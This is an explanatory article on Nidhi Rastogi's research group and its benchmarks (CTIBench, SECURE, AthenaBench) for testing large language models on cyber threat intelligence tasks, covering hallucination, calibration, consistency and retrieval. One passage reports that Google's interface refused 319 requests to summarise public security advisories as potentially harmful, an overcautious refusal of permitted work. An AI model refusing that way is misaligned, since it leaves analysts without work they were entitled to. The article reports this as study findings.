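# Nidhi Rastogi on the limits and risks of large language models in cyber defense

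## What Rastogi has said about LLMs in security work

Nidhi Rastogi is an assistant professor of software engineering at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) in New York State, where she leads the AI4Sec Research Lab. In *About Nidhi Rastogi*, she lists her research interests as cyber threat intelligence, explainable AI and data science, and says the lab has 20 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Since 2024, the lab has tested large language models (LLMs) on tasks that computer-security staff do. These AI systems are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions and instructions in words.

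Rastogi thinks defenders should use LLMs, but should evaluate them first and have a person check the output. She has made few public remarks on the subject, mainly on a podcast and in a university news story, both from 2025. She explains her view more fully and precisely in papers written with her students, who are usually the first authors, and the findings in those papers belong to the group.

### What a threat-intelligence analyst does

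Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is the collection and analysis of information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit, which organizations use to plan their defense. Most of the work is reading. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability disclosures, malware reports and summaries of attack campaigns among the raw material. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues) divides the work on public sources into three stages: triage (deciding which items deserve attention), a deep search on those items, and the drafting of a report. Teams have more text than they can read, and little of it follows a fixed format. An LLM can summarize or label a long report in seconds, so an analyst could draw on sources that now go unread.

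Much of the analyst's output, though, consists of standard labels rather than prose, because other teams and their software need them. A single flaw can have several. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of CVE-2024-20092, a flaw listed under that number in CVE, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. According to the entry's short description, a component named vdec can write data outside the memory reserved for it because the code lacks a bounds check, and an attacker with local access could use this to gain higher privileges.

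The analyst first looks for the root cause and names it from CWE, a public list of weakness types that had 944 identifiers in January 2026. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the list, advises analysts to look for the words that name the mistake rather than what an attacker can do with it. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some of MITRE's advice. Here "local escalation of privilege" is a consequence, and the mistake is the out-of-bounds write, which is CWE-787. Not every description separates the two so clearly, and many CWE entries are similar.

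The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. Four ratings describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and the last three are the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the vdec flaw, the attacker must be local, the attack is simple and needs low privileges but no action by a user, the damage stays within the component, and all three harms are high.

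The CVSS standard assigns each rating a number and calculates the score from those numbers. The impact part is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³), or about 5.87, where 0.56 stands for "high" harm. The exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 1.83. The sum is 7.71, which the standard rounds up to 7.8, a "high" severity. Only reading the description takes judgment. Someone who mistook the local attack for a network attack would get 8.8, and someone who also missed the need for privileges would get 9.8, which is "critical". A team that patches in order of score would then fix this flaw before more urgent ones.

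The analyst also records what attackers do with a vulnerability, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that gives each attack technique an identifier. If an incident report describes an intruder who used the vdec flaw to gain higher privileges, the matching entry is T1068, Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. One report often yields several techniques. Alam and colleagues give the example of Janicab, a piece of Mac malware whose four-sentence description yields four techniques. Janicab recorded audio, took screenshots, used the system's task scheduler to keep itself running and carried a valid Apple developer signature to get past security checks. Defenders care about the identifiers because ATT&CK links techniques to countermeasures.

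The hardest thing to establish is who is behind the attack, and nothing in the vdec entry helps. The analyst has to wait for reports of real intrusions and compare the malware, servers and habits in them with the records of known groups. In one example from AthenaBench, by Alam and colleagues, the clues include malware that receives commands through Google Sheets and Google Drive and spreads from free web hosting. The answer is APT41, a Chinese espionage group. Groups share tools and change their methods. They also go by several names (CHRYSENE and OilRig are the same Iranian group), so even checking an answer takes some knowledge. The evidence is nearly always incomplete, but it is easy to write a confident paragraph naming a culprit even without evidence.

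In *Minerva*, Alam and colleagues point out that even a small error in an identifier can "propagate incorrect intelligence". Identifiers are fed into automated tools and other organizations' databases, and people may never look at the original text again.

### Warnings and interviews since 2024

The first warning was also the most strongly worded. It appeared in June 2024, when Rastogi and three doctoral students, Md Tanvirul Alam, Dipkamal Bhusal and Le Nguyen, released CTIBench, a benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) that covers most of the steps above. In the introduction, Alam and colleagues write that LLMs could let analysts use more sources than ever before, but that they misread technical text and are prone to hallucination, meaning fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. The resulting intelligence may be wrong or unreliable, they write, and acting on it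 against a real attack "could be disastrous". The passage reached security professionals the same month through Infosecurity Magazine's *Academics Develop Testing Benchmark for LLMs in Cyber Threat Intelligence*. The forecast is reasonable, but the four researchers describe no defender who was harmed by acting on a model's false intelligence.

Their section on limitations also warns that someone could deliberately use an LLM to write and spread "compelling but false threat intelligence reports", which might mislead decision-makers, waste resources or provoke the wrong response. CTIBench does not test for this and leaves the measurement to future research. The problem differs from hallucination because the defender's own model may work perfectly and still summarize a forgery. Comparing the summary with the report would not reveal that the report is false.

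Rastogi discussed the work at more length on April 29, 2025, on a machine-learning interview series hosted by Sam Charrington. According to the show notes, TWIML AI Podcast's *CTIBench* (2025), she traced security AI from hand-written rules to LLMs that speed up analysis by supplying context. She also discussed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which the notes describe as essential for keeping models up to date with emerging threats. A RAG system searches a document store for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question, so the model can answer from this week's advisory even if its training ended a year ago. The method depends on the search finding the right passage. In the group's own 2024 experiments with one small model, retrieval raised the score on one set of questions and lowered it on two others.

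According to the notes, Rastogi also argues that benchmarks matter because they expose a model's limitations and blind spots. The notes list several future directions for her lab, including developing reliable mitigation techniques, improving explainability (showing why a system reached its answer), and monitoring "concept drift" in threat-detection models. Concept drift occurs when attackers change their methods over time and the attack patterns a detector has learned no longer fit. An LLM with old training data has a similar problem, but retrieval can give it a new document, while a drifting detector generally needs new training examples, and someone has to notice the drift first. Explainability is an older commitment of the AI4Sec Research Lab, which promises AI solutions "designed for easy interpretability" on its home page.

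Rastogi's best-known remarks come from an RIT story dated June 10, 2025 in *Nidhi Rastogi*, the university's list of news about her. The security news site OODA Loop carried it as *Researchers develop cybersecurity test for AI being used by Google*. In it, she asked, "Is the LLM reliable and trustworthy?" and "Will it hallucinate?" She said people "should embrace using AI", but "there should always be a human in the loop". She also said, "We're not blindly following AI but smartly integrating it into our lives." She gave the need for a human in the loop as the reason for building benchmarks, which show what the models are good at.

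According to the same story, Google, Cisco and the security company Trend Micro were already using CTIBench, which suggests that the industry found the question worth asking. The story's claim that there had previously been no way to tell whether an LLM could work as a security assistant goes too far. The CTIBench paper lists earlier security benchmarks, including one from Rastogi's own group, but criticizes them as too narrow or mostly tests of memory.

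As of February 2026, RIT's list showed no later interview, so her more recent position has to come from co-written papers, which show that it has moved a little. In AthenaBench, released in November 2025, Alam and colleagues found that GPT-5 and other models of its generation were still weak at naming attackers and recommending defenses, and they called for models built specifically for CTI work. The group and its partners then trained some in *Minerva*. Their method relies on the standard labels, since a program can check whether a CWE or ATT&CK identifier is correct and reward the model accordingly. The group, which in 2024 was mainly measuring other people's models, was by 2026 also trying to fix the faults.

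### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Together, Rastogi's remarks and the group's papers claim that LLMs fail at security work in specific ways, that general benchmarks miss those failures, and that a person must therefore review the output. The third claim does not necessarily follow from the first two.

The failures in the first claim reduce to four faults, all of which the vdec flaw can illustrate. Suppose a model's knowledge cutoff, the end date of its training data, falls in 2023, and an analyst asks it about CVE-2024-20092 by number alone. The model has no information about the flaw, so its knowledge is outdated. Describing a weakness anyway is hallucination. Giving an unqualified answer despite being told to say when it lacks information is overconfidence, and naming a different weakness when the analyst repeats the question is inconsistency. Retrieval may fix the outdated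 knowledge but leave the other three faults whenever the search finds nothing.

Hallucination is the only one of the four faults that Rastogi names in a direct quotation. The podcast's show notes mention outdated knowledge when summarizing what she said about retrieval. Overconfidence and inconsistency appear only in co-written work, chiefly *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of LLMs as security advisers for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and power grids. *SECURE* describes ChatGPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, giving confident answers about security flaws discovered after its training, and reports how much several models' answers varied over five runs. Because these are group results, a sentence such as "Rastogi warns of overconfidence" would wrongly credit her alone.

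The papers base their claim about general benchmarks on what those benchmarks contain. GLUE tests the understanding of ordinary language, and MMLU asks exam questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Alam and colleagues argue in the CTIBench paper that such tests "fail to capture the practical aspects of cybersecurity", and their conference slides add that existing CTI benchmarks focus mainly on memorization. This narrow criticism is surely right, because a test with no vulnerability descriptions cannot show how often a model mislabels them. Neither the CTIBench paper nor SECURE includes the comparison needed to support the stronger claim that general scores mislead, so that a security team that bought the model with the best general score would end up with a model that was worse at security analysis. In AthenaBench, Alam and colleagues later criticize the group's own SECURE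 and CTIBench for relying on fixed data, which go out of date as threats change.

Rastogi's claim about human review matters most in practice. In SECURE, Bhusal and colleagues recommend that a person "review and validate LLM responses before implementation", especially where wrong data could disrupt operations or endanger people. They also recommend monitoring and adjusting how confident the models are. These two recommendations are somewhat in tension. If a model's stated confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, a team could review only the doubtful answers, but Rastogi's "always" rules that out. Her co-authored work is less absolute in places. For example, the CTIBench paper presents the benchmark as a way to speed up incident response by automating the triage and analysis of alerts.

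The models' faults alone also don't establish that a person must review the output. The reviewer has to be more likely than the model to notice a given error, and has to have time to look for it. Time is the harder condition to meet, because the case for using an LLM began with the fact that analysts cannot read everything. Checking a CWE label properly means reading the description it came from, and checking an attribution means reading the whole report and some of the group's history. Doing this for every answer uses up much of the time saved. Reviewers who only glance at an answer can't judge it by its fluency, since hallucinated text is fluent too.

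## Tests of whether a model knows what it does not know

Reviewers could save time if models reliably flagged the questions they could not answer, and SECURE is the group's main test of whether they do. In 2024 Bhusal and colleagues gave six sets of questions to seven models, all now long out of date: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Gemini-Pro 1.5, two sizes of Meta's Llama3, and Mistral's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

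Two sets contain a total of 2,036 multiple-choice questions on the parts of ATT&CK and CWE that concern industrial systems. Another two contain true-or-false statements about vulnerabilities published in 2024. The models also had to summarize the risk described in 1,000 government security advisories and calculate 100 CVSS scores from ratings in the prompt. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, drafted the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Graduate students in computer security checked them, discarding 32 of the true-or-false statements and correcting 22.

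The researchers left the models' temperature at 0.7, which they say is the default. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one at random. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. If "True" has a probability of 80% and "False" 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to 88% and 12%. The model would still return "False" about one time in eight, so a single answer depends partly on chance.

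### The same statements with and without the record

The most informative comparison in SECURE is between its two true-or-false sets, which share the same 466 statements, such as "User interaction is required for the exploitation of the CVE-2024-0017 vulnerability." In the KCV set, the prompt also included the CVE record, so the model only had to read it. The VOOD set left out the record, and no model could know the answer because all of their training data ended before 2024. Both prompts told the model to return "X" if it did not know, and on VOOD Bhusal and colleagues counted only X as correct.

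| Model | Training data ends | Correct with the record (KCV) | Declined without it (VOOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | December 2023 | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemini-Pro | November 2023 | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | September 2021 | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| Mistral-7B | September 2021 | 64.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama3-8B | March 2023 | 82.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama3-70B | December 2023 | 85.2% | 27.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 78.3% | 8.4% |

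ChatGPT-3.5 declined about 39 of the 466 statements and answered the rest anyway. A model that always declined by answering X would get 100% on VOOD, so a VOOD score means little without the KCV score, which would be zero for the same model. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini-Pro did well on both tests, usually answering correctly when they had the record and declining when they didn't, which is what a security team would want.

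Models that were better at reading records were not necessarily better at declining to answer. Llama3-70B read records slightly better than the smaller Llama3-8B but declined only half as often. The age of the training data doesn't explain the differences either, since ChatGPT-3.5 and Mixtral have the same cutoff and Mixtral declined eight times as often. Bhusal and colleagues credit the stronger safeguards of closed models, which developers don't release for download, but ChatGPT-3.5 is also closed and declined least often. A more likely explanation is how OpenAI and Google trained their newer models.

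VOOD is also a fairly easy test of its kind. A CVE number contains a year, so the number alone could be enough for a model whose training ended in 2021 to decline to judge a statement about CVE-2024-0017. A model gets no such hint when an analyst describes a flaw in some product without giving a number or a date, so I expect ChatGPT-4's 88% overstates how well it recognizes what it does not know.

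Models can also decline to answer for the wrong reason. When Bhusal and colleagues asked for summaries of the security advisories, Google's interface refused 319 of the 1,000 requests to Gemini-Pro as potentially harmful because they contained details of vulnerabilities. The advisories were public, and the prompts contained all the information the model needed to summarize them.

When models did answer a VOOD statement, they mostly answered "True". Bhusal and colleagues say this tendency to agree may be a sign of hallucination, and also suggest that the models may have been applying what they had learned about older vulnerabilities to new ones. Either way, it could mislead analysts, who often come to the model with a suspicion. If an analyst asked whether a new flaw lets an attacker run code remotely, the model would tend to say yes, whether or not it was true.

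When the models were given the record, their errors were instead mostly rejections of true statements. This is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of statements. If most were true, most errors could be wrong denials even if the models had no preference for "False". But on VOOD, both "True" and "False" were always wrong, so the preference for "True" came from the models.

Having the record did not always help. One statement attributed CVE-2024-36039, a flaw in the database library PyMySQL, to improper escaping of JSON values. JSON is a text format that stores data as pairs of keys (the names of items) and values (their contents). According to the record, the library failed to escape the keys, meaning it did not neutralize characters that have a special function in database commands. All seven models accepted the statement as true, so asking a second one would not have caught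 the mistake. A developer who relied on them might have escaped the values and left the flaw in place.

### How much a model's stated confidence is worth

Bhusal and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 and Llama3-70B to give the probability that each of their answers was correct. They used the multiple-choice questions on CWE, repeated them at five temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, and averaged the stated probabilities. They then sorted the answers into five confidence bands. Accuracy fell with confidence, most clearly in the lowest bands.

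This counts against a blanket charge of overconfidence, because both models' stated confidence carried information.

The models' stated confidence was not necessarily calibrated, however. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. ChatGPT-4 consistently stated higher confidence than Llama3-70B but scored slightly lower on the same questions in the main test (89.6% against 90.4%). A rule such as "check every answer below 90% confidence" would therefore have meant different things for the two models.

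The models had probably also seen the CWE list in training, since it changes slowly. Llama3-70B's confidence was informative on the CWE questions, but on VOOD the same model answered 73% of the statements even though it had no basis for an answer and was explicitly allowed to decline. Confidence may be least useful on new vulnerabilities, where defenders need it most. An analyst would also normally see the confidence from only one run, which varies more than an average over five.

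### Five runs of the same calculation

Bhusal and colleagues measured inconsistency by having each model calculate the CVSS scores five times and taking the standard deviation of the results. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B varied more than most. Larger models were generally more consistent, although ChatGPT-4 varied slightly more than Gemini-Pro and Llama3-70B, and Mixtral was more consistent than its size would suggest.

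Steadiness and accuracy did not go together. In the main test, ChatGPT-4 missed the correct score by 0.81 points on average, the best of the seven, while the steadier Llama3-70B missed by 1.54. An error of that size could raise the vdec flaw's score from 7.8 to 9.3, and its rating from "high" to "critical". Getting the same answer twice is therefore weak evidence that it is right, though if the answers differ, at least one must be wrong.

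The prompt probably made the results worse, because it limited the models to returning a number even though the formula takes several steps. When the researchers also asked for an explanation, the average error fell by 21% for ChatGPT-4 and 14% for Llama3-70B, but the calculation took up to 35 times as long. A working security team would do better to use an ordinary CVSS calculator, which gives the same correct answer every time. The test is more useful for measuring how much the models' answers vary than for showing how to score vulnerabilities.

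### Retrieval and fine-tuning as repairs

SECURE tests retrieval, a method Rastogi favors, on Llama3-8B. Bhusal and colleagues split material from MITRE's catalogs and the CVE records into passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Software turned each passage and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gave the model the passages whose numbers were most similar to the question's.

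Retrieval raised the score on the ATT&CK questions from 82.1% to 86.6%, but lowered it on the CWE questions from 83.9% to 77.3% and on KCV from 82.8% to 60.5%. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the search may have returned irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones.

The KCV comparison is probably unfair, because it seems to have compared a model that was given the right record with one that had to find it. The researchers write that the questions in this trial came without source links as context, which would put all versions of the model on an equal footing. Yet the unmodified model's 82.8% is exactly its KCV score in the main results, where the prompt contained the right record. It could hardly have scored that high without the record. On VOOD, which uses the same statements but provides no record, Llama3-8B declined 56.4% of the time, so it could have judged at most 43.6% of them correctly.

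Measured against that 43.6% ceiling, the 60.5% is a gain of about 17 points or more. Retrieval was much worse than giving the model the correct record, but apparently a good deal better than giving it nothing. A security team can also avoid some of the loss by having a program look up the CVE number directly instead of searching for text with a similar meaning. The fall on the CWE questions is better evidence against retrieval, because neither version started with the answer in its prompt, and the retrieved passages seem to have interfered with a model that had already learned much of the material.

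The group also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on specialized material. They used web pages and 10,000 instructions, with answers written by a larger Llama model. The fine-tuned model scored 84% on the ATT&CK questions and 85% on the CWE questions, both small gains, and 76% on KCV. Bhusal and colleagues call the KCV score comparable to the original, but it is almost seven points lower. So high a score suggests that the model had the records in its prompt. If it did, the extra training made it worse at using them. Fine-tuning also leaves a model with a knowledge cutoff, so it cannot replace retrieval for vulnerabilities that appear after that date.

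Later evidence is much more favorable to retrieval, provided that the search suits the task. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CTIConnect*, compared ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, under three conditions: no documents, ordinary retrieval, and retrieval designed for the task. On questions that link one catalog to another, such as naming the CWE entry behind a CVE, the average F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers, was 4.5% without documents, about 65% with ordinary retrieval and 97% with task-specific retrieval. The score without documents is so low partly because some questions call for a specific entry among more than 200,000.

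In the specialized method for these questions, the model first rewrites the description in the catalog's vocabulary, and the system then searches with the rewritten version. On naming root causes, Llama-3-8B, a model of the size used in SECURE's retrieval trial, scored 5% without documents, 56% with ordinary retrieval and 91% with the rewriting step. The poor results of 2024 therefore reflect the quality of the search more than a small model's ability to use a good document.

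Ordinary retrieval could still lower accuracy: when GPT-5 had to list the ATT&CK techniques in a passage from a threat report, its score fell from 83% without documents to 74% with them. Cheng and colleagues explain that the model can copy a wrong entry from the search results into its answer. The score rose to 90% when the model first split the passage into separate actions and the system searched for each one.

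They also checked whether the search had found the right evidence in 100 cases. When it had not, GPT-5 scored 42% and Llama-3-8B 18%. The stronger model could partly rely on what it had learned in training. But F1 gives no credit for declining to answer, so these figures don't show how often a model recognized that the documents didn't contain the answer, which a defender who relies on retrieval also needs to know.

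### Guessing and consistency in late 2026

The best recent figures on guessing come from outside security. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers six broad fields, including law, health and software engineering, but has no separate category for cybersecurity. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers 3,000 open questions once, without tools such as web search. To measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, the firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, and calls the result the hallucination rate.

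Leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, shows no improvement in OpenAI's next release, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so broad knowledge still does not guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it should.

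The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the rest, or just under 5% of the total. Artificial Analysis reports a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together with the 50% rate, this implies that Opus was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. Choosing it over Carbon would bring about seven more correct answers and 12 more wrong ones per hundred questions, which could be a bad trade for a security team that acts on answers without checking them.

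These rates also don't show that models have become worse since ChatGPT-4, which answered only 12% of the VOOD statements. The year in a CVE number showed that those statements were beyond its training. A hard question about law or medicine has no such sign, and a model may have partly learned the answer. Rerunning KCV and VOOD on current models would allow a direct comparison, and new CVE records keep providing material that no model has seen.

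Models are also still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Some of the other models did far worse, so a team that picks a small, cheap model should test it for consistency as well as accuracy.

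These figures do not transfer directly to threat intelligence. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for an analyst who works mainly with text. However, telling two similar CWE entries apart takes expertise, unlike counting the coffee mugs in a picture.

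## Tests on the tasks of a threat analyst

SECURE tested models as advisers on industrial control systems, while CTIBench tests them on a threat analyst's tasks: labeling and rating flaws, listing an attacker's techniques and naming the attacker. Alam and colleagues ran five models on CTIBench and presented the results at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They set the temperature to 0, so chance affected the answers less than in SECURE.

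### The five tasks and the 2024 scores

The largest task has 2,500 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4o drafted most of them, largely from MITRE's catalogs. Human reviewers then removed questions with more than one right answer and corrected errors in the answer keys.

Two tasks each use 1,000 vulnerability descriptions from 2024. The answers come from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service that adds labels and scores to CVE records. In the first task, the model names the CWE entry for the vulnerability's root cause. In the second, the model gives the eight CVSS ratings and a program calculates the score from them, whereas SECURE required the model to do the arithmetic. The second task's result is the average difference in points between the calculated score and the NVD's, so lower is better.

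For technique extraction, the model reads 60 descriptions of malware and lists the ATT&CK techniques in each. The prompt includes the full list of identifiers. Alam and colleagues grade the answers by F1, so a model that found three of Janicab's four techniques and added an incorrect one would score 0.75.

The last task is attribution. The researchers took 50 reports from security companies, replaced the names of the attackers and their campaigns with a placeholder, and asked the models who was responsible. An answer is correct if it gives the group's name or an alias, and plausible if MITRE lists the group it names as related to the correct one.

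| Model | Questions | Root causes | Severity error (points) | Techniques (F1) | Attribution: correct | Attribution: correct or plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 1.31 | 0.64 | 52% | 86% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 1.09 | 0.46 | 38% | 74% |
| Llama3-70B | 65.7% | 65.9% | 1.83 | 0.47 | 52% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 67.2% | 1.57 | 0.31 | 44% | 62% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 44.7% | 1.91 | 0.16 | 28% | 36% |

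ChatGPT-4 led or tied on every task except severity, but it mislabeled 28% of the root causes. On attribution, it named the right group for 26 reports, a related group for 17 and an unrelated group for seven.

The usefulness of a plausible answer depends on what the team does with it. ChatGPT-4 attributed a report on MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, to APT35, another Iranian group with similar targets. That answer might be good enough for a briefing on which governments threaten an industry, but a team that searched its network for APT35's malware and servers could miss the intruder.

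In one of the seven clear failures, the correct answer was APT41, a Chinese group, but ChatGPT-4 named APT29, a Russian one, on the grounds that it had been active since 2012 and carried out state-sponsored espionage. That description also fits APT41, so it doesn't favor either group. A reviewer who only checked those statements about APT29 would have missed the error.

### How one rating changes a severity score

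Analysts abbreviate each of the eight CVSS ratings, writing PR:N, for example, when an attack needs no privileges and PR:L when it needs low ones. For one flaw in CTIBench, in the Tenda AC10 router, the ratings mean that the attacker can attack over a network, the attack is simple, it needs no privileges, it needs no action by a user, the damage stays within the vulnerable component, and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

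The impact part of the score is 5.87, the same as for the vdec flaw. The exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The sum, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8, which is "critical". If the attacker needed an ordinary user account, PR:N would become PR:L, and the factor for privileges would drop from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability would then be about 2.84, and the score would be 8.8, which is "high".

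The router flaw's description, which Stanford's AIMS Lab reproduces with the models' answers, doesn't indicate whether the attacker has to log in. All five models chose PR:N (no privileges required), which matched the NVD, but given that description the choice was partly a guess. Alam and colleagues found that models often misjudged privileges, scope, and the harms to confidentiality and integrity, probably because the descriptions leave out the necessary detail.

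All five models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it, and the two Llama models did so most. Another flaw on the Stanford page allows only a local denial of service and scores 4.4. Both Llama models also rated the harm to integrity as high, which raises the score to 6.0.

The NVD's ratings are not always a sound standard either. That denial of service requires System privileges, which the NVD rates as a high requirement. The vdec description has similar wording, but its record rates the privilege requirement as low. A high rating would lower the vdec score from 7.8 to 6.7. A model that treated the two flaws alike would be marked wrong on one of them.

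*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight security benchmarks, describes a clearer case. The description of CVE-2021-42141 mentions only denial of service, but CTIBench's key rates all three harms high, for a score of 9.8. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated only the harm to availability high, for a score of 7.5. At least half of the models in the audit that gave a readable answer also arrived at 7.5, which CTIBench counts as 2.3 points too low.

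### Whether older models fail on newer threats

Alam and colleagues tested whether models do worse at attribution, technique extraction and identifying root causes when the material dates from after their training cutoff, as they would if outdated knowledge were a general weakness. Only the attribution results give much evidence of such a decline.

ChatGPT-4 correctly attributed 18 of the 31 reports from before its cutoff (58.06%) and 8 of the 19 later ones (42.10%). The standard error of a difference between such small groups is about 14 percentage points, so a gap of 16 could easily be chance. Llama3-70B had identical figures, but Gemini-1.5 and Llama3-8B each got a larger share of the later reports right (42% against 35% for Gemini-1.5). Alam and colleagues write that every model except Llama3-8B did better on older reports, but this is true of Gemini-1.5 only if plausible answers are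 counted along with correct ones.

Scores for technique extraction changed little. ChatGPT-4's F1 score fell from 0.65 to 0.62, while Gemini's rose from 0.44 to 0.53. For the root-cause task, the researchers added a set of vulnerabilities from 2021, many of which could have been in the models' training data. Four of the five models did slightly worse on these than on the 2024 set, so any earlier exposure gave no visible advantage, though the 2021 descriptions may have been harder.

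The likely reason is that the tasks differ in how much a model has to remember. A vulnerability description contains most of what it needs to find the root cause, and the CWE list changes slowly. For techniques, the prompt even supplies the identifiers. Attribution means comparing a report with a group's past, which the model must already know because it is not in the prompt.

The multiple-choice questions also depend mostly on recall. When Alam and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to reason before answering, it wrote about six times as much text, but its score rose only from 71.0% to 71.8%. Llama3-8B's score fell from 61% to 56%.

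Outdated knowledge is therefore a serious problem when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, as with the unseen vulnerabilities that the models tested in SECURE should have declined to judge. CTIBench offers little evidence that an old model reads new descriptions less well than old ones.

### Why a second model is a weak check

A team without time to review every answer might put each question to two models and look only at the disagreements. This works best if the models make different mistakes.

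ChatGPT-4 got 29% of the multiple-choice questions wrong and Gemini-1.5 got 34.6% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.29 × 0.346, or about 10%, of the questions. Alam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between the two models' errors. If this is the ordinary correlation, with each answer scored as right or wrong, both models were wrong on 0.10 + 0.52 × √(0.29 × 0.71 × 0.346 × 0.654), or about 21%, of the questions. Gemini would then have been wrong on about 73% of the questions ChatGPT-4 got wrong, compared with 35% if the errors were independent.

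Adding more models would not have solved the problem, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. All five were wrong on 293 questions, compared with about 15 if their errors had been independent.

Two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert the team. The correlation doesn't show how often that happened, but Berriche and colleagues provide newer evidence from models tested in 2026. Across the eight benchmarks, they looked for questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. A system built on GPT-5.4 checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources. It found the key right in 65% of cases, which means the models that agreed had usually made the same mistake. It found the key wrong and the models right in 24%, and the rest were uncertain or had both answers wrong. Human reviewers confirmed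 46 of the 50 verdicts they sampled.

Some shared errors come from poor questions. One question on the Stanford page is about the mitigation that "aims to create an allowlist for valid input", a list of the inputs a program will accept. All five models chose "Use canonicalized data". The official answer is "Assume all input is malicious". That phrase opens CWE advice that goes on to recommend allowlists, but it doesn't describe one itself, so a person without the source page might well have answered wrong too.

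### What CTIBench leaves out

GPT-4o helped write the questions, which may have favored ChatGPT-4, a model from the same company. The material is all in English, although attackers and the people who track them write in many languages. Each task also comes with its text already selected, whereas Chen and colleagues built CyberThreat-Eval around the stages of real analysts' work.

Leakage is a growing problem because CTIBench's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. The underlying CVE records and threat reports are also public. Developers still use the benchmark. *MiST* (September 2026), a project on training models for security, includes CTIBench's multiple-choice and root-cause tasks in its tests.

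A score also depends on how the tester handles unreadable answers. When Berriche and colleagues ran CTIBench's original software on Gemma-4, an open model from Google, it gave the model 100% on root causes. The software could read only two of the 1,000 answers, both correct, and ignored the rest. With corrected prompts and scoring, Gemma-4 got 70.9%.

### AthenaBench and the newest scores

In AthenaBench (November 2025), Alam and colleagues tried to solve the problem of aging data. Their software collects new records from the NVD and ATT&CK within a chosen range of dates and removes duplicates. The published version has 2,000 root causes and 2,000 severity ratings from January to July 2025, 3,000 knowledge questions, 500 technique questions and 100 attributions. In a new task with 500 attack scenarios, the model must choose the defenses that ATT&CK recommends.

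The refresh happens only if someone reruns the software. Berriche and colleagues tested newer models in April and May 2026 on a set of the same size, 8,100 items. The table combines the two teams' results and uses AthenaBench's original scoring throughout.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 78.7% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Techniques | 35.8% | 76.0% | 68.6% | 82.2% |
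| Root causes | 63.1% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| Severity | 84.7% | 85.4% | 85.8% | 88.6% |
| Defenses (F1) | 15.1% | 32.6% | 40.7% | 60.1% |
| Attribution | 31.0% | 39.0% | 33.0% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 on some tasks, but this does not show a decline because the two teams ran the models under different settings. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best models can probably do better now than the last two columns show.

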